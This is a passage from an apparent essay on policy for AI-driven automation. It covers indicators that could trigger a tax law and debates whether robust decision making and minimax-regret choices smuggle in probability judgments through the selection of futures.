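Imas suggests starting from possible outcomes and asking what would have to be true for each. For labor's share to stay high, for instance, people must be willing to pay considerably more for services that involve a human. Economists could measure this willingness now, but he argues that they don't yet have such data. Other triggers could be based on the indicators discussed earlier, such as how much labor goes into making new machines. Trammell said on the same podcast that capital's share of the value of US computers and electronics, counting suppliers, has been stable at around 50%. A sustained rise in that share could justify passing the tax law before labor's share of total income changes.

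### Do probabilities come back through the choice of futures?

Critics object that these methods still rely on judgments about probability. Analysts have to decide which futures to include, and leaving one out treats it as too unlikely to matter. If they test a policy in a thousand futures and report that it succeeds in 900, readers may take this as a 90% chance of success, although the number depends on how the analysts chose the futures.

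The invented table is easy to manipulate in this way. Suppose someone adds a third future in which the limit is far and an early tax seriously damages growth, so that acting now costs 5 while the other options cost the same as before. The largest regret from acting now rises to 5, and preparing becomes the minimax-regret choice. The result is the same whether the new future has a probability of 30% or one in a million.

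Defenders of robust decision making answer that the futures are meant to show what makes a policy fail. Analysts can then ask how likely those conditions would have to be before another policy became better. In the original table, the chance of "near" would have to reach 27% before acting now became better than preparing, so people who put that chance at 5% and at 25% can both support preparing without settling their disagreement. Analysts can also start with a wide range of futures and let critics add others.

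This answer works when analysts use the futures to find such thresholds. It doesn't justify presenting the proportion of successful runs as a probability, or making a minimax choice that depends on one very unlikely future. Analysts should therefore publish the list of futures and say which ones would change the decision if removed.
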